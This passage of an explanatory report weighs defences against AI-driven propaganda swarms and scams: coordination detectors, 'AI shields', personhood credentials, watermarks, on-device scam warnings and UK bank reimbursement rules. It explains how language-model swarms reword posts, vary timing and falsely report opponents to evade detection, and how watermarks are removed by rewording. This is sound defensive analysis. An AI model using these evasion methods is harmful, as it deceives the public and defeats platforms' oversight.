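Comparing the wording of posts works less well when a language model writes them, and the model can also vary the slang and posting times. Other traces remain, such as shared links, targets, devices and internet connections. Separate devices like those GoLaxy planned would hide some of these traces, but cost far more than rewording a post. Schroeder and colleagues accept that no detector will catch everything, and aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover.

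Detectors can also wrongly flag real people as a network of fake accounts. Members of a trade union may all post the same link within minutes because an organiser asked them to. An AI swarm could imitate that pattern, and a platform that responded by lowering its detection threshold would wrongly remove more activists.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor constantly for coordination, under public audit. They doubt that companies would do so voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. App stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a government could use such a rule to punish platforms it dislikes. An audit would offer some protection if it counted the real accounts removed as well as the fake ones.

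They also propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. A user's own device could score the posts, so nobody else would need to know what that person reads. But the shields would also share users' feedback, which a swarm could manipulate by falsely reporting its opponents and vouching for its own posts. A mistaken label would harm a real person in much the same way as a false accusation of being a bot.

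Testing these tools is difficult because defenders cannot see how a real swarm makes decisions. The researchers suggest testing them on simulated swarms released into an artificial social network. That would expose crude weaknesses, but a detector could reliably catch the simulated swarms and still miss an attacker who works differently.

Some of the specialists whom Kelley and colleagues consulted wanted to answer propaganda with persuasive bots. Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use such bots against its critics. They would allow it only with independent oversight, clear labels and evidence of an actual propaganda campaign. Honest bots would also be at a disadvantage, because they could not impersonate people or invent outrage.

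### Proving that a user is a person

Personhood credentials would make it harder for attackers to create many accounts. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential, perhaps by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing their name. In a well-designed system, each site sees a different code for the same person. The site can limit each person to one account, but cannot compare codes with other sites to track them across the web.

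If credentials limited each person to one account, an attacker would need a hundred people to run a hundred personas. Some attackers already have enough people, because scam compounds hold thousands of workers and could force them to register. Other operators could buy credentials from people who need the money. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a post, so its owner could let a model write everything.

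Identity checks would place much of their burden on honest users. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Anonymous credentials reduce that danger, but someone still has to issue them, and a repressive government could refuse them to its opponents.

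The researchers suggest periodically rechecking credential holders to limit hijacking, and charging a symbolic subscription fee as another deterrent. At a dollar a month, a thousand personas would cost $12,000 a year. A spammer who earns a few cents per account could not afford this, but a state could. A platform could exclude fewer people by making credentials optional and asking for them only where the number of people matters, such as in a poll. But if it ranked all unverified posts lower, people without documents would lose much of their audience.

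### Labels and watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern in text that shows where it came from. In one common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 words contains about 100 favoured words, give or take seven. If a text of that length contains 140, anyone with the rule can be almost certain that the model wrote it.

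Watermarking works only if the person running the model wants it to. The software that picks each word adds the pattern, and an attacker with an open-weight model can use software that does not. Someone who starts with watermarked text can have another model reword it. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short posts. In a post of 20 words, the same proportion would be 14 favoured words, but about 6% of ordinary posts would reach that number by chance.

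A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a person wrote the text. Rules that require AI labels have the same weakness, because fraudsters have little reason to obey them. Labels are more useful for honest publishers. A news organisation can digitally sign a photograph to help others check its origin and confirm that it is genuine, though signatures can't identify every fake. The election specialists in the Google-led workshops had some hope for this approach.

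Software that guesses whether unwatermarked content is AI-generated also needs constant updating. A child-safety specialist worried that detectors for today's image generators would stop working when attackers moved to a different kind of model.

### Warnings during a conversation

Software can warn someone of a scam while the attacker is still building trust. Gressel and colleagues proposed software that looks for the typical sequence of a romance scam and could run on the target's phone without sending the messages to a company. It can follow a conversation from a dating app to an encrypted messaging app only if it has access to both. This is less intrusive than monitoring by a company, but the phone's owner still has to let software read their private messages.

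False alarms remain a problem because scams are rare among conversations. Their number depends on three rates:

**false alarms per scam caught = (share of honest conversations flagged × honest conversations) ÷ (share of scams flagged × scams)**

The detector in the earlier romance-scam example catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. When one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, it raises about 11 false alarms for every scam it catches. Catching 99% of scams would only reduce this to about ten. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest conversations would reduce it to about one, so a designer should usually work on false alarms first.

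Waiting to warn the target until someone asks for money also reduces false alarms. If one in 50 conversations that reach that point is a scam, the original detector would raise about one false alarm for every two scams it caught. But by the time of the request, the target may have spent weeks becoming attached to the scammer and may not believe the warning.

### Payment delays and reimbursement

A bank usually cannot see the conversation between a scammer and a victim, but it can see an unusual payment to a new account. Instant transfers leave little time to act, and criminals quickly move the money on. In the UK, banks that sent money to scammers recovered 16% of the value of the claims they had to reimburse, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Holding a suspicious payment gives staff time to call the customer, which some banks call "breaking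 the spell". Holds also delay legitimate payments, so banks have been moving from simple limits on the amount to more targeted checks.

Banks have a stronger reason to make these checks if they pay for the scams they miss. Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim to eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim is tricked into making a transfer. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse claims from customers who took too little care, though vulnerable customers have more protection.

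Charging the receiving firm gave every firm a reason to look for mule accounts among its own customers. That could reduce the supply of mules, which Herley saw as the main limit on theft from bank accounts.

Frontier Economics, which evaluated the policy for the PSR, estimates that APP scams in the first year were about 21% below their 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Fraud prevention and administration cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

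The rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier Economics relies partly on comparisons between firms. The five that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates reduced theirs by 23% at most. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. The interviews are more convincing. One firm said its new liability had prompted the chief executive to order a review, which led to payment holds, new detection models and clearer warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

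Some fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rule does not cover. Annual losses from scams that used them rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, the net benefit would disappear. But Frontier Economics also expects that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, which would make the true benefit larger than its estimate. The evaluation could not measure either effect.

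Critics of reimbursement worry that it will make customers careless. Firms rejected 3% of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months (PSR, 2026), but this is weak evidence that customers were careful, because firms told Frontier Economics that this ground for refusal is hard to use. Low awareness of the policy is a better reason to doubt the objection, since only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of it.

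The PSR also reports that victims got back 88% of their losses, which is higher than the 65% figure because it excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a customer's own accounts are generally outside the rule, and romance-baiting scams often use both. Reimbursement may therefore help least with the frauds that chatbots seem best suited to. Reimbursement rates also vary by bank, from 21% to 94%, although some of that range reflects differences in record-keeping.

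But APP losses rose 22% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, which counts a case when the bank closes it. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to come forward, so some of these losses may predate the rule. Others may fall outside it, but old cases should be a shrinking share of the total, so the increase is a reason to doubt that the first year's improvement will last.

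Banks can stop a payment but have little control over where a scam begins. Two-thirds of APP scams start on technology platforms, according to the UK Finance report covered in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). UK Finance wants stronger obligations for technology and telecommunications companies. Its members would benefit from sharing the losses, but the argument for charging receiving banks also applies to platforms, since a company that paid for some of the losses would have more reason to remove fake profiles and advertisements. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the reimbursement policy for December 2026, but the PSR regulates payment systems, so making social networks pay would probably require action by Parliament or another regulator.
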